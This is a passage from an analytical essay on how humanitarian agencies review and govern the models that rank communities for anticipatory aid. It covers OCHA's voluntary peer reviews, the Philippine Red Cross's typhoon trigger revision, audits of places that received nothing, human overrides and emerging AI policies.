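Peer review is voluntary. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's current *Data Science* page invites interested partners to submit a model. OCHA doesn't seem to require reviews even for its own plans. The Centre's *What is anticipatory action?* lists model reports for Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Chad, Nepal, Niger and the Philippines, but none for Malawi or South Sudan. However, British government actuaries and the Centre for Disaster Protection evaluated Malawi's trigger separately.

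The non-profit Partnership on AI studied the review process through workshops with the Centre's staff. Its *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) found that organisations do not have to make the changes reviewers recommend, and that reviewers may never learn whether anyone followed their advice. An organisation can also leave unflattering details off its model card. Under the 2019 draft, it has the final say on whether to publish the results, so published reviews may be more favourable than unpublished ones. One idea from the workshops was to tell agencies that using a model without review is irresponsible, but the Centre still relies on requests.

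Few reviews have come out recently. The Centre for Humanitarian Data published five in July 2023, and the latest in its listings, on the Conflict Alert System, is from September 2024. The global version of the 510 model came out in 2026 and apparently has no published OCHA review. Journal referees got its developers to acknowledge several weaknesses, but a journal cannot stop an agency from using the model.

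### Checks that the reviews leave out

Reviewers of a community ranking also need to know what the aid is for and which places may be missing from the records. The table compares six checks with the 2019 checklists and the three reviews described above.

| Check | Status | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Written welfare target and moral weights | Target partial, weights absent | The organisation defines the predicted outcome and the planned action |
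| List of proxies | Partial | It lists the predictors, but need not explain how the predicted outcome differs from need |
| Reporting completeness by area | Partial | Reviewers ask about missing data and bias, but not what share of need each area records |
| Audit of low-ranked places | Absent | A checklist asks whether anyone has compared predictions with ground truth, but not in which places |
| Date for re-testing | Absent | The typhoon review asks how often developers retrain the model, without setting a date |
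| Rule for suspension | Absent | The Burkina Faso review suggests a way to halt one release, not to withdraw the model |

A good reviewer can go beyond the checklist. Doug Specht, who did the ethical review of the INFORM Risk Index, warned about how this global index of disaster and crisis risk treats missing data, including gaps linked to international sanctions (CAMRI, *Doug Specht undertakes ethical review for UN report on INFORM Risk Index*). But data completeness is too important for checks on it to depend on which volunteer is available.

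The last two checks would be easy to add. The typhoon report could have required a test of the model 180 days after every damaging typhoon, whether or not money was released, and set a minimum recall for passing. One failure would be weak evidence against the model, as with Typhoon Kammuri. Suppose a sound model falls below the minimum in one storm out of five. If the storms are independent, it will fail three times in a row less than 1% of the time, so it would be reasonable to suspend a model after three consecutive failures.

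The agencies would also need a fallback, or suspending the model would leave people without early aid. In the Philippines, the wind triggers could keep releasing money while the developers repaired the model. The rule should name who decides whether to suspend it. CERF and IFRC are the obvious candidates because they control the money.

### How the Red Cross revised its protocol

The Red Cross has a stronger check than OCHA's peer review, because IFRC can refuse to fund a protocol. The Philippine Red Cross's first typhoon protocol, from 2019, released aid if the 510 model predicted three days ahead that more than three municipalities would have more than 10% of their houses totally damaged.

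When Typhoon Paeng approached in October 2022, the model reached the trigger with only 56 hours left. The Philippine Red Cross asked to go ahead anyway, and IFRC made an exception (IFRC, *Philippines Typhoon Paeng EAP Early Action Update*).

At a workshop afterwards, staff and volunteers said the trigger was too high. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Annual 2024 Report* (2025) describes how the Philippine Red Cross then revised the protocol with its local branches, changing the triggers and adding six branches. A Validation Committee checked the new version, and IFRC approved it in September 2024, almost two years after Paeng.

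When Typhoon Fung-wong arrived in November 2025, the revision's wind rule, which was not in the 2019 trigger, released the money. Of the 176 houses that got roof kits, 139 were in Quezon and Quirino, two of the provinces whose branches the revision had added. Most of these families would probably have received nothing from the fund under the old protocol.

Still, a local branch benefits from a lower trigger because it then receives money more often. The revision would be more convincing with a count of the false alarms and misses that the old and new triggers would have produced in the same past storms. IFRC reports that the designers analysed historical wind and damage, but its public summary doesn't include this comparison.

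### Who hears from places that got nothing

After-action reviews can find faults that a technical reviewer would miss. In February 2025, the Philippine Red Cross reviewed its response to the previous year's typhoons, including cases in which it had not activated the protocol and might have missed a storm. A more accurate model would not have fixed the main problems, which were outdated lists of recipients, incomplete lists of suppliers and too few trained workers (IFRC, *Early Action Protocol 2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

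The Red Cross also asks recipients what they thought of the aid. In a survey of 155 people after Fung-wong, 137 rated the roof kits very good. About 39% said their roofs were intact, and another 39% reported only small holes or minor leaks. IFRC concludes that the kits helped reduce severe damage, and the people interviewed described visible differences between houses with and without them. This conclusion is plausible, but the report gives no damage figures for the houses without kits.

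Nobody seems to collect the views of communities left out of the programme as systematically as those of the people it helps. The protocol budgets 1,718 Swiss francs for community engagement, about 0.3% of its total, which covers feedback from recipients. A local committee checks the list of recipients, so a family missing from it may be able to object. But the Red Cross introduces these committees only in shortlisted wards, so people elsewhere have no committee to approach.

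WFP and the Philippine government sent cash to over 42,000 households before Fung-wong, then reviewed the work themselves. WFP's *After-Action Review (2025)* (2026) lists the social welfare department, WFP, some local governments and humanitarian partners as participants. Local governments can speak for neglected villages, but they may also have helped decide which villages were left out.

Researchers can ask communities what they want before a programme begins. Ground Truth Solutions' *Prevention is better than cure* reports that people in Chad often blame inadequate aid on agencies not listening to them. The organisation studied what people in one flood-prone province wanted from anticipatory action and developed a survey for wider use. Agencies could give the same survey to people in places they do not plan to help.

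A complaints line helps find individual mistakes, but it can't replace an audit. People need a phone, time and a belief that complaining will help, so the communities that send few damage reports may also send few complaints. If an agency reranked places by the number of complaints, it would favour well-connected towns again.

Appeals also need their own funding, or a community that proves its score was wrong will still get nothing. The agency could reserve 5% of the budget for successful appeals and answer every appeal within a few days. It should also explain low ranks, so that a village can point out, for example, that 300 of its houses are missing from the model's data.

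### When staff overrule the model

People on the ground often have information that a model lacks, such as news of a collapsed bridge or a recent earthquake, like the one that struck Cebu before Kalmaegi. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026) warns more generally that AI without human guidance can miss local context and amplify biases in its data.

Some triggers already leave room for judgement. Before one drought activation that WFP describes, OCHA's Centre validated the trigger and the agencies consulted national authorities. The Philippine protocol also lets a technical group start early action under certain conditions when none of the three triggers has been met, but it has no procedure for stopping once the action begins. IFRC attributes this to the short lead time, which is reasonable for a typhoon three days away, when carpenters may already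 be working on roofs. A drought plan leaves much more time to stop because months pass between forecast and harvest.

Officials may bring back the bias that the model was meant to remove. The study discussed earlier found that US disaster decisions shifted with a county's political alignment with the president. Even an honest official may favour places that are already well recorded. A town with a good road and an energetic mayor can give officials far more reasons to move it up the list than a village with no phone signal can.

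Agencies can test whether overrides help. Staff should record each change, who made it and why, before they know what damage the storm did. Suppose that over several storms they move 30 communities into the group that gets aid and 30 out of it. If the storms destroyed 20% of houses in the first group and 12% in the second, the changes made the ranking match the damage better. If the figures were reversed, the changes made it worse. The comparison is fair if the aid was cash, because cash prevents little damage to houses. But surveyors must count damage the same way in both groups, or better reporting in the communities that got aid will make the overrides look correct.

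### New policies on AI

Most humanitarian workers now use AI, but few work under a formal policy for it. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in which 93% had used AI tools and 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. In a January 2026 follow-up, 95% used AI, and the share with a policy was still below a quarter. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) attributes much of this use to individuals adopting commercial tools, so the figures show little about how agencies govern the models that rank communities.

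OCHA labels the contents of its site for AI-assisted prototypes as not for decision-making and requires each prototype to list its owner, purpose and data sources. The same label would be useful on a damage map that nobody has checked in the field. The *Briefing Note on Artificial Intelligence and the Humanitarian Sector* (2024), from OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, lists bias and opacity among the immediate risks of AI. The *SAFE AI* framework offers humanitarian organisations tools for reducing and documenting such risks when they buy or design a system.

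In June 2026, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement drafted a resolution on technology, which the Netherlands Red Cross helped write. The draft, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), urges members to develop oversight and would commit them to consulting affected people and creating ways for them to give feedback. It also encourages "human-centred" AI with guardrails and asks members to share lessons when technology fails.

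The draft resolution would give some support to the people who check a ranking, particularly if its commitment to feedback extended to communities that got no aid. But it doesn't require anyone to test a model before using it or specify who may suspend one. The working group it proposes to carry the resolution forward and report on progress could write both rules.
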